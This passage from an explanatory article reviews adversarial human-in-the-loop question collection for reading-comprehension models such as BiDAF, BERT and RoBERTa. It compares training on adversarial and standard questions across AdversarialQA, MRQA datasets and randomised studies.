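| Model's F1 on SQuAD | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
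| How often workers beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task (up to five questions) | 9.2 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Questions that passed the answerability check | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human EM on the test questions | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because it is faulty. To separate the two, Bartolo and colleagues had at least three other people answer every validation and test question, and kept a question only if at least one of them gave the writer's answer. They note that this also removes some valid but difficult questions. The training questions did not go through this check. Reviewers looked only at a sample of each worker's tasks, for example 11 out of 100, and discarded everything from workers whose success rate fell below 80%. The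 training sets therefore probably contain more faulty questions than the test sets, and the RoBERTa set probably contains the most.

The human scores come from comparing one randomly chosen checker's answer with the writer's. They fall as the model gets stronger, so some of the added difficulty affects people too. But EM is about 13 to 16 points below F1 on each set, which suggests that checkers often found the right part of the passage and marked a slightly different span. With only one reference answer per question, even a careful reader would score well below 100.

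### What the writers asked

Bartolo and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each set by the kind of reasoning they require. The passage stated the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those in the BiDAF set. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. The overlap is lower in the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets partly because the website advised workers to avoid words from the passage.

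Some of the questions need facts that the passage doesn't give. One passage lists the cast of the film *Stormy Monday*, including Tommy Lee Jones and Sting, and the question asks which musician was in it, so the reader must already know that Sting is a musician. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two officials took office earlier, when the passage gives only the two dates. Comparisons made up 11% of the sampled questions in the BiDAF set but only 1% in the BERT set and 3% in the RoBERTa set. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so workers who tried them were more likely to fool it. Questions that need background knowledge and questions that need several steps of reasoning both became more common as the models got stronger.

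The model in the loop filters the questions people write. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD is the extreme case, in which the model always fails and every question is accepted.

### Retraining the same model with a different random seed

Each of the three models has an EM of zero by construction on the questions written against it. This does not show that BERT, as a type of model, cannot answer the questions in the BERT set. To test whether the failures were specific to one training run, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

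| Model, tested on the questions written against it | Original EM | Retrained EM | Original F1 | Retrained F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 5.9 | 26.7 |

These are test scores. On the validation questions, the retrained BERT had a slightly higher EM, 19.7. None of these models was trained on adversarial questions.

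The improvement comes from how the questions were selected. Suppose seven out of ten retrained copies of BERT would answer a question correctly, but the worker happened to face one of the other three. The question would go into the BERT set even though most copies can answer it. Workers kept trying until the model failed, so they will have collected many such questions along with ones that expose BERT's real weaknesses.

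Any gain from adversarial training has to be larger than this effect before it counts as learning. For example, after training on 10,000 questions of the same kind, RoBERTa scores 41.0 F1 on the RoBERTa set, which is 35 points above the original RoBERTa's 5.9 but only 14 above the retrained RoBERTa's 26.7. The baseline also varies between experiments, so it is safest to use the one from the same experiment. In a later comparison, a BERT trained only on SQuAD scored 35.9 on the BERT set, rather than the earlier 29.4.

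Using several copies of the model during collection can reduce the number of accidental failures. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial NLI* for a related task, in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In the second and third rounds, workers wrote each attempt against one of several RoBERTa models trained with different seeds. RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second round's test questions and 20.4% on the third's, compared with 33% for random guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general. That seems right, since errors peculiar to one copy would not pull the others so far below chance.

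There is similar but weaker evidence for AdversarialQA. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of models on SQuAD and tested them on all three sets. Scores generally fell as the model in the loop got stronger, even for models that no worker had attacked, so a stronger model in the loop seems to lead to questions that are harder for every model. BERT and RoBERTa seemed to do slightly worse than expected on the sets written to defeat them, but two models are too few to be sure.

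### Training on 10,000 adversarial questions alone

Bartolo and colleagues then trained new models on each adversarial set separately. For comparison, they trained others on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages, so the number of questions and the choice of passages can't explain the differences. The table shows RoBERTa's mean F1 over ten runs.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
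|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Each of the three adversarial training sets raised RoBERTa's scores on all three adversarial test sets, by 3 to 19 points. They also lowered its score on standard questions, and the loss grew from 2.8 points to 10.7 as the model that question writers had to defeat got stronger. BERT's score on SQuAD fell similarly, from 82.7 to 80.6, 75.7 and 71.7.

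A stronger model in the loop did not produce better training data for the adversarial tests. RoBERTa scored highest on the BiDAF and BERT tests when trained on the BiDAF set. On the RoBERTa test, it scored 39.9 after training on the BiDAF set and 41.0 after training on the RoBERTa set, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. BERT scored highest on all three adversarial tests when trained on the BiDAF set. BiDAF was already far behind the best models in 2020, so a dataset can remain useful for training after newer models overtake the one people wrote it to defeat.

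The comparison with SQuAD does not isolate the effect of having a model in the loop. The passages match, but different people wrote the SQuAD questions in 2016, under different instructions and for different pay, and those differences could account for some of the effect. Kaushik and colleagues removed this problem by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model.

### Transfer to DROP and Natural Questions

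Bartolo and colleagues also tested the same models on two other datasets, DROP and Natural Questions. DROP has many questions that require comparing or counting, and its question writers had to defeat a BiDAF model. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into a search engine, without a model in the loop. Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions whose answer is a single span of the passage, which left 1,418 test questions from DROP and 982 from Natural Questions.

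| Training questions | RoBERTa on DROP | BERT on DROP | RoBERTa on Natural Questions | BERT on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 39.4 | 28.9 | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| BiDAF set | 55.4 | 50.6 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| BERT set | 52.6 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa set | 51.2 | 47.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |

Training on the BiDAF set improved F1 on DROP by 16.0 points for RoBERTa and 21.7 for BERT. Similarities between the two datasets probably explain much of this gain. Comparisons make up 60% of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues sampled, and the BiDAF set has more of them than the other two adversarial sets. The question writers for both datasets were also trying to defeat BiDAF.

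Natural Questions is a better test of whether adversarial training harms performance on ordinary questions. Training on the BiDAF set did no harm there and may have helped a little. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points, which is not much larger than the standard deviation of 3.1 between runs of the SQuAD-trained model. Training on the RoBERTa set lowered BERT's score by 5.8 points. The pattern was the same on SQuAD, where scores fell only slightly with data written against a weak model but fell further when the model was strong.

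Bartolo and colleagues tuned the models on validation questions from DROP and Natural Questions, which helped them somewhat on both tests. The SQuAD-trained models were tuned the same way, so the comparisons are fair, but someone without labelled questions from a new dataset might get lower scores on it.

### Adding the questions to full SQuAD

SQuAD is freely available, so few people would train a model on adversarial questions alone. Bartolo and colleagues added each adversarial set to SQuAD's full training set separately, then added all three at once, which raised the adversarial share from about 10% to about 26%. The table again gives RoBERTa's F1.

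| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| SQuAD + BiDAF set | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD + BERT set | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD + RoBERTa set | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD + all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

The loss on standard questions disappeared. RoBERTa's SQuAD score stayed between 86.3 and 86.9 whichever adversarial sets were added to its training data. Its score on the RoBERTa set, the questions written to defeat RoBERTa, rose by 19.2 points when one set was added and by 26.0 when three were. BERT's SQuAD score also barely changed, while its score on the RoBERTa set rose from 28.9 to 54.2. These gains are measured against models retrained on SQuAD with new seeds, so they exclude the effect of retraining.

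Adding all three sets clearly worked better than adding one, but the reason is uncertain. Using all three tripled the number of adversarial questions, raised their share of the training data and brought in questions written against different models. An experiment with 10,000 questions drawn evenly from the three sets would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Even the best models scored well below people on the harder sets. RoBERTa trained on all the data was behind people by 4.4 F1 points on the BiDAF set, 11.8 on the BERT set and 21.0 on the RoBERTa set. Bartolo and colleagues warn that sets written to defeat weak models may become outdated as tests, and the BiDAF set was already nearly outdated in 2020. Other adversarial datasets have become outdated too. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared people with ten language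 models on four of them and found that two, the fact-checking set FM2 and the general-knowledge set Bamboogle, had been easier for skilled models than for skilled people since 2022.

### New attacks on the retrained model

A fixed test set can only show whether a model answers questions that defeated an older one. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* also reports a harder test, in which people tried to write questions that would defeat the new model.

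That 2021 paper first repeats the earlier comparison over six runs, with similar results. Adding all of AdversarialQA to SQuAD raised RoBERTa's F1 on the RoBERTa set from 26.4 to 53.1 and its EM from 15.8 to 41.7.

In the live test, a program assigned each worker at random to a model without revealing which one it was. Workers asked up to 50 questions each and earned a bonus for every failure that an expert confirmed. To stop a few busy workers from dominating the result, the main measure is the average of the workers' individual success rates:

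Error rate = (1/number of workers) Σ (confirmed model errors / questions asked)

Workers defeated the RoBERTa model trained only on SQuAD 20.7% of the time and the one also trained on AdversarialQA 17.6% of the time, a relative drop of about 15%. With all the questions pooled, the rate fell more, from 21.4% to 15.5%. On the fixed RoBERTa set, the number of answers marked wrong by exact match fell by about 31%.

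The size of the live improvement is uncertain because only 33 workers faced one model and 40 faced the other. It is plausibly smaller than the improvement on the fixed test questions, since those came from the same collection effort as the training questions, while the new workers could look for whatever weaknesses remained. Adding synthetic questions generated from AdversarialQA lowered the error rate further, to 8.8%.

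### Why BiDAF learned so little

BiDAF's results look very different from those of the other two models. The table gives its F1.

| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 54.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| BiDAF set | 20.9 | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.5 |
| RoBERTa set | 20.2 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Full SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Full SQuAD + BiDAF set | 69.7 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
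| Full SQuAD + all three | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |

After training on the BiDAF set alone, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind. That is lower than its score after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, and about half its score after retraining on full SQuAD. It also lost more than 30 points on standard questions, where BERT and RoBERTa lost two or three. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that BiDAF has an inherent limit on what it can learn from these questions.

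Part of the problem is that 10,000 questions are too few for BiDAF. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained 20 kinds of model on SQuAD samples of different sizes. Cutting the training set to 10,000 questions lowered BiDAF's EM from 67.4 to 48.5, but RoBERTa-large's only from 87.0 to 82.6. BiDAF has to learn most of its reading ability from the training questions, whereas RoBERTa gets much of it from pretraining.

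A shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, though. BiDAF scored 54.3 on SQuAD after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. Adding all three adversarial sets to the full SQuAD training set raised its adversarial scores by only 6 to 12 points, compared with 10 to 26 for BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF's performance on standard questions did not fall.

BiDAF can learn from some kinds of adversarial questions. Training on distractor sentences doubled its score on AddSent, because the distractors followed patterns that a small model could pick up. Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models on DROP, where RoBERTa-large scored 74.1 EM and BiDAF's 51.4 nearly matched BERT-base's 52.6. But many DROP questions ask which of two teams or groups had more of something, so a model that only learns to pick one of the two will often be right.

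Results on ReCoRD, a dataset of news stories with fill-in-the-blank questions, are closer to those on AdversarialQA. Its builders removed every question that a strong model without pretraining had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues trained several models on ReCoRD. Those without pretraining all scored below 40 EM, including BiDAF at 30.9, while BERT's base version scored 58.5 and RoBERTa's large version 77.6. Questions that one model without pretraining gets wrong seem to be hard for other such models too, even after they train on similar questions, but pretrained models can learn to answer many of them.

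This suggests that BiDAF's limit has more to do with missing pretraining than with its size. A model can learn from a few thousand questions that it sometimes needs to know whether someone is a musician, but not which people are musicians. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained on text containing many such facts and paraphrases, so fine-tuning only has to teach them to rely less on matching words. Size may matter as well. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained two pretrained versions of ELECTRA on the same mix of SQuAD and AddSent examples, and the small version lost 15 EM points on SQuAD while the base version gained 4.5.

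### Why stronger models in the loop cost more accuracy

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the adversarial questions, but their performance on standard questions fell more when the adversarial questions had been written to defeat a stronger model. Bartolo and colleagues think this is because those questions were less like SQuAD's. Their counts support this, since overlap with the passage fell and the need for background knowledge rose from one set to the next. Adding all of SQuAD to the training data removed the loss entirely, which also supports their explanation. If the models had learned habits from adversarial questions that conflict with answering standard ones, some loss should have remained.

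They suggest that overfitting may explain why the RoBERTa set compared better with the BiDAF set once SQuAD was added. On its own, the RoBERTa set was often worse training data than the BiDAF set, even for adversarial tests. Combined with SQuAD, it was slightly better on all three adversarial tests when the model being trained was RoBERTa. Perhaps a model trained on the RoBERTa set alone memorises particular questions, and adding SQuAD prevents this. But SQuAD might also help by teaching basic skills that the RoBERTa set rarely exercises, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

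An experiment with generated questions is evidence against memorisation as the main cause. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes training a question generator on each set and then training RoBERTa on 87,598 of the generated questions. F1 on SQuAD was 80.4 with questions modelled on the BiDAF set and 77.9 with questions modelled on the RoBERTa set, and training on the BiDAF-style questions again gave better results on all three adversarial tests. The order was the same even though RoBERTa was not trained on the original questions. The generated questions could have kept some quirks of the originals, but a difference in the kind of question is the simpler explanation.

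Faulty training questions could also produce this pattern. If they are most common in the RoBERTa set, as the answerability checks suggest, training on that set alone exposes a model to more wrong or ambiguous answers, and adding SQuAD reduces their share. Running the same checks on the training questions and retraining on those that pass would show how much of the performance loss comes from faulty questions and how much from difficult ones.

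## Adversarial against standard questions: accuracy on unfamiliar datasets

Kaushik and colleagues designed their 2021 study to isolate the effect of having a model in the loop, which the AdversarialQA experiments could not do.

### How the randomised study worked

The study randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would answer incorrectly, another did the same for ELECTRA, and the third wrote standard questions without a model. Both models were the large versions, trained on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions. On held-out questions of the same kind, BERT had an EM of 73.1 and ELECTRA had an EM of 74.2.

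Each group wrote five questions on each of the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. All writers earned $0.75 per passage, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. Unlike AdversarialQA's writers, they could also submit questions that the model answered correctly. Including these questions makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding.

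Each group produced about 50,000 questions. For every passage, Kaushik and colleagues counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled BERT. Call this number k. They dropped the passages where k was zero and built three training sets from the rest:

1. The fooling questions are the k questions that BERT got wrong.
2. The random draw is k questions picked at random from the same five, whether or not they fooled BERT.
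3. The standard questions are k questions picked at random from the five that the third group wrote on that passage.

If two questions on a passage fooled BERT, each set includes two questions on that passage. The sets therefore cover the same passages and are the same size, with about 11,300 training questions each. The same procedure with ELECTRA gave three sets of about 14,600. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in skill, but they did differ in how much they could earn, so the study measures the combined effect of the model, the instructions and the bonus.

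The fooling questions and the random draw share many questions. The BERT sets have 11,330 training questions from 3,412 passages, so k, the number of questions per passage that fooled the model, averages 3.3. A random draw of k questions from a passage's five contains k²/5 fooling questions on average. Over all the passages, questions that fooled BERT therefore make up at least 3.3/5 of the random draw, or about two-thirds. Any difference in results between the two sets comes from the remaining third or less.

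Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, alone and combined with the original 23,100 questions, and reported the average of ten runs for each experiment. RoBERTa's results are the easiest to interpret because nobody in the study wrote questions to fool it, and because some of the published scores for ELECTRA are near copies of BERT's, which looks like an editing mistake.

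### Results on AdversarialQA

The first test used questions that other people had written for AdversarialQA. The table shows RoBERTa's EM after training on questions from the BERT sets.

| Training questions | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.9 | 26.5 | 15.7 |
| Fooling | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 |
| Random draw | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 |
| Standard | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
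| Original + fooling | 49.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| Original + random draw | 50.6 | 35.7 | 24.6 |
| Original + standard | 43.4 | 26.6 | 16.1 |

Training on questions that fooled a model beat training on standard questions by 9.1 points on the RoBERTa set, 10.2 on the BERT set and 6.3 on the BiDAF set. The extra training data alone can't explain this, because adding standard questions to the original data raised EM by less than half a point on the two harder sets, while adding fooling questions raised it by more than nine. The random draw did about as well as the fooling questions.

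The advantage was smaller in other combinations. Training on questions that fooled ELECTRA gave scores 4.3 points higher on the RoBERTa set than training on standard questions, but only 0.7 points higher when each was combined with the original data. BERT scored lower on the BiDAF set when trained on fooling questions alone (25.1) than when trained on standard questions (30.1). Training on adversarial questions usually improves performance on other adversarial questions, but the size of the gain depends on which model the writers faced and which model is being trained.

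### Results on the twelve MRQA datasets

The results were very different on the MRQA datasets, most of which were not written to defeat a model. This table again gives RoBERTa's EM. In each of the last three columns, the training data is the original questions plus one of the BERT sets.

| Test data | Nothing added | + fooling | + random draw | + standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 61.9 | 58.2 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
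| NewsQA | 38.6 | 33.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| TriviaQA | 47.5 | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| SearchQA | 39.7 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA | 48.1 | 47.2 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| Natural Questions | 55.3 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| BioASQ | 47.7 | 41.2 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| DROP | 37.2 | 43.3 | 46.5 | 40.2 |
| DuoRC | 38.6 | 32.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| RelationExtraction | 74.4 | 61.3 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| RACE | 33.7 | 31.7 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
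| TextbookQA | 36.4 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 40.9 |

Adding the fooling questions lowered EM on ten of the twelve datasets. Of the three additions, standard questions gave the best result on nine datasets, and the random draw did best on the other three (DROP, BioASQ and RACE). Some gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, which was typically about one point, but the gap on NewsQA is much larger. Adding standard questions raised EM there by 5.6 points, and adding fooling questions lowered it by 4.7.

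Every addition lowered accuracy on SearchQA, including the standard questions. A likely reason is that SearchQA's questions are clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, paired with text from a web search, so their writers never saw the passages. The original training questions are search queries, so their writers hadn't seen the passages either. The study's writers all had the passage in front of them, and their questions may have taught RoBERTa to expect a closer match between question and passage. This doesn't explain why adversarial questions lowered accuracy more than standard ones.

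DROP is the clearest exception. Without the original data, RoBERTa scored 24.4 on DROP after training on the standard questions, 34.1 after training on the fooling questions and 38.1 after training on the random draw. This is consistent with the fact that DROP's questions were themselves collected adversarially.

Adding the original data protected accuracy on standard questions less here than adding SQuAD did in the AdversarialQA experiments. On held-out Natural Questions examples, RoBERTa scored 72.6 with fooling questions added and 73.5 without them. But on the questions that the study's third group wrote, it scored 58.3 after training on the original data plus fooling questions and 75.0 after training on the original data plus standard questions. The original data seems to have protected accuracy mainly on questions like those it contained.

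### Comparing with nothing or with new standard questions

Whether adversarial questions help on unfamiliar data depends partly on what they are compared with. Someone who already has adversarial questions needs to know whether adding them helps, while someone deciding which kind of question to pay writers for needs to know whether they help more than the same number of new standard questions. Papers often report only the first comparison.

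Kaushik and colleagues published enough scores to answer both. The table gives the average EM over the twelve MRQA datasets, calculated from those scores.

| Model trained | Model the writers faced | Nothing added | + fooling | + random draw | + standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | BERT | 46.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa | ELECTRA | 46.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| BERT | BERT | 20.2 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
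| BERT | ELECTRA | 20.2 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The random draw beat adding nothing in all four rows, and the fooling questions did so in three. In the third row, the random draw raised BERT's average by more than 13 points, but standard questions about the same passages raised it by 15. The improvement over adding nothing therefore doesn't show that adversarial questions in particular make BERT more robust on unfamiliar data. BERT probably gained mostly from seeing questions that people had written about a passage in front of them, which are common in the MRQA datasets and missing from the original training data.

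Standard questions had the highest average in every row, with the random draw second and the fooling questions third. Their lead over the random draw is only 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the four rows are not independent because they reuse the same questions and test sets. This is too little evidence to conclude that trying to fool a model makes questions worse for unfamiliar data. But the study also gives no sign of an improvement that might justify the extra cost of adversarial questions, which comes from the bonuses.

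Adding fooling questions did worse than adding none in only one row, RoBERTa with questions written against BERT. The ELECTRA sets are larger and come from different writers and partly different passages, any of which could explain why they did better. RoBERTa's averages differed by 2.2 points even between the two sets of standard questions, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

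Testing only on the original kind of question would not have revealed these differences. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. For fine-tuned models, the score on SQuAD largely predicted the average score on the others. They call a model's advantage over this prediction its effective robustness. The idea also applies to the first row of the table, with Natural Questions in place of SQuAD. RoBERTa scored between 72.6 and 73.0 on held-out Natural Questions examples whichever set was added, but its MRQA average ranged from 42.2 to 47.7. The fooling questions reduced its effective robustness.

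Training on adversarial questions that the passage doesn't answer seems to do little harm to accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions, averaged 53.7 on five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 54.5 for models trained on SQuAD 1.1.

### Why the random draw did better than the fooling questions

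Questions that fooled BERT were worse training data than a random selection of questions from the same writers. This may seem odd, since a model's errors are supposed to show what it still has to learn. Kaushik and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kinds of question each set contains. The table counts the first words of the 1,130 development questions in each BERT set.

| First word | Fooling | Random draw | Standard |
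|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

Questions with "when" are about a third as common among the fooling questions as among the standard ones. The ELECTRA sets show the same pattern, with 86 questions about dates among the fooling questions, 157 in the random draw and 223 among the standard questions. BERT and ELECTRA were probably good at finding dates and names. Writers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else, and when they did ask for a date, the question was less likely to fool the model. The writers' choices affect both adversarial sets, and selecting only the successful questions skews the fooling set further.

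A model trained on the fooling questions therefore gets few examples of a common and useful kind of question. It might learn that the answer is rarely a date, which isn't true of most other datasets. This would explain why models trained on the random draw usually score between those trained on the other two sets when tested on the MRQA datasets.

People who have written such questions describe the same incentives. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe trying to defeat a strong model with 100 questions. The model was good at dates and names, even when a passage contained several distracting names. It often failed when a question needed a long answer or asked for both "what" and "why". One trick was to ask for the "full location" of a television show's plot. The model selected "South Pacific Ocean",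 while their own answer was "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean". They judged many of their successful questions unnatural and probably unhelpful in real use. They are three people with training in linguistics, but their experience fits the counts from hundreds of crowdworkers.

Some of the fooling questions in the randomised study look unnatural too. One writer asked "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which combines two questions and is hard to answer with a single span. The random draw includes "Who created True Detective?", which anyone might ask.

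Faulty questions could produce the same ranking, since selecting questions the model gets wrong also selects for writers' mistakes. Checkers in the study looked at only about 20% of the questions. They removed all of a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked questions were invalid, so many isolated errors could remain. Checking all the fooling questions, then resampling them to match the standard mix of question types, would show how much faulty questions and the mix of types each contribute.

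The question types may also explain part of the exception on DROP, which has many questions about numbers. In samples of 100 questions from each BERT set, 18 in the random draw required numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of the fooling questions and 7 of the standard ones. RoBERTa's scores on DROP follow the same order. But the samples are small, and the ELECTRA sets don't fit the explanation. Samples from all three had between 8 and 10 numerical questions per 100, yet RoBERTa scored 6.6 points higher on DROP after training on the random draw than on the standard questions.

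Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, has raised the same concern about test data. He argued in a keynote abstract for *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2022) that adversarial collection can skew a dataset until it no longer represents the intended task. He still considered the method useful for collecting training data. The randomised study suggests that training data can be skewed in the same way, at least when it consists only of successful attacks.

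### A second randomised comparison with the opposite result

The study has several limits. Its original training set was about a quarter the size of SQuAD's. Its 100-word passages leave little room for questions that combine distant facts, and many of the MRQA passages are much longer. The question writers also faced models that were fairly easy to fool and did not change during collection.

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, ran a second comparison with random assignment. Their passages were longer, up to 600 word pieces, and their model, a large ELECTRA already trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and synthetic adversarial questions, was much harder to fool. Writers earned a bonus for fooling it but didn't have to succeed. After checking, each group contributed 2,000 questions, and a new large ELECTRA was trained on them.

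| Test data (F1) | 2,000 standard questions | 2,000 adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 MRQA datasets | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| SearchQA | 16.5 | 36.6 |
| DROP | 28.1 | 43.4 |
| TextbookQA | 31.3 | 41.1 |
| NewsQA | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| SQuAD | 84.9 | 85.0 |

Adversarial questions gave better results than the same number of new standard questions on all twelve datasets, although the gain on SQuAD was negligible. Even without SearchQA and DROP, where the gains were largest, the average advantage was 4.7 points. This matched comparison directly contradicts the earlier result.

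Chance may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Models in the Loop* gives a single score for each setting, whereas the 2021 study averaged ten runs, and training on 2,000 questions can give erratic results. However, *Models in the Loop* also tested settings in which a text generator suggested questions that writers could accept, edit or ignore. Including those without suggestions, all 16 adversarial settings had higher MRQA averages than any of the 4 standard ones. The lowest adversarial average was 54.5, and the highest standard average was 54.3.

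Three pairs of these settings are especially useful because both settings in each pair used the same generator, which had trained only on SQuAD. The pairs differ from one another in how the program chose which suggestions to show. In each pair, training on the adversarial questions gave a higher MRQA average than training on the standard questions, by 4.0, 0.7 and 5.2 points.

The question writers' low success rate may be a better explanation. Only 1.86% of the adversarial questions in *Models in the Loop* fooled the model, so its adversarial training set consists almost entirely of failed attempts. In the earlier study, questions that had fooled BERT made up about two-thirds or more of even the random draw. Perhaps trying to fool a model leads people to write more varied questions, which improves accuracy on unfamiliar data, but a high success rate lowers it by filling the training set with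 odd or faulty questions. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither was designed to test it.

The number of questions could matter as well. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to the 2,000 new ones reduced the advantage of adversarial questions on the MRQA datasets from 6.8 points to 4.0. The advantage might disappear with the earlier study's 11,300 new questions and 23,100 original ones. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues also note that adversarial collection tends to help more when there is little training data, and suggest that greater variety is the reason.

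Kaushik and colleagues had proposed letting writers edit existing questions to keep them from drifting towards a few odd types of question. Giving writers machine-written suggestions only partly tests this proposal, because editing those isn't quite the same as editing questions from a natural source. Writers with suggestions fooled the model more often, up to 9.5% of the time, but no assisted setting scored higher on the MRQA datasets than the 58.8 achieved with adversarial questions written without suggestions.

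### More rounds of collection

Another possible reason for the disappointing 2021 result is that the writers faced the same model throughout, so they could keep exploiting any weaknesses they found. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether collecting examples repeatedly against an improving model works better. They used natural language inference, the statement-judging task of *Adversarial NLI*, so the result may not carry over fully to question answering.

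Three groups wrote statements about ten passages over 20 rounds, with up to 550 statements per round. The first group wrote without a model, the second wrote against the same RoBERTa model throughout, and the third wrote against a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round. The test set consisted of about 1,000 statements that researchers had written about the same passages without a model.

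Standard data gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the model trained on data from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Data from the group with the unchanging model also gave higher accuracy than standard data, by a smaller margin. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one, but Wallace and colleagues found that a few adversarial statements were still better value than many standard ones, because accuracy with standard data soon levelled off.

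These gains were limited to the ten passages. On two outside datasets, the models from all three groups had about the same accuracy as one another and as the model they had started from. The outside test is closer to the MRQA comparison, and even after 20 rounds, adversarial data had no advantage on it. The test on the ten passages shows that adversarial collection can cover a fixed set of texts more thoroughly, which also helps with questions that nobody wrote to fool a model.

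This study and *Models in the Loop* got different results for how much adversarial data is needed to match or beat standard data. Adversarial data was ahead with only 2,000 examples when training ELECTRA, but needed several rounds to catch up when training RoBERTa. The models' different starting points may explain this. The RoBERTa models had already trained on three large inference datasets, so a small batch of unusual examples could teach them little about the basic task. The new ELECTRA had never seen a question-answering example, so each varied question could teach it something.

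None of these comparisons used a model that answers questions without fine-tuning, as present-day chatbots usually do. Awadalla and colleagues tested early models of this kind, with up to 175 billion parameters. The best model given a few examples in its input, instead of being fine-tuned, did about as well on unfamiliar datasets as the best fine-tuned model, despite scoring more than ten points lower on SQuAD. Fine-tuning GPT models on more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, reduced their effective robustness. Because such models already do well on unfamiliar text, their accuracy without fine-tuning is harder to improve on, and training on either adversarial or standard questions could make them less general.

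## How the share of adversarial data changes accuracy

The randomised studies kept the number of questions equal and varied the type. Anyone who has both standard and adversarial questions must also decide how much of each to use. In January 2026, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh recommended a mix of 80% standard and 20% adversarial data. Their results probably reflect the amount of standard data more than the share of adversarial data.

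### The mixed objective

Fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all training examples. If a fraction a of them are adversarial, the average splits into two parts:

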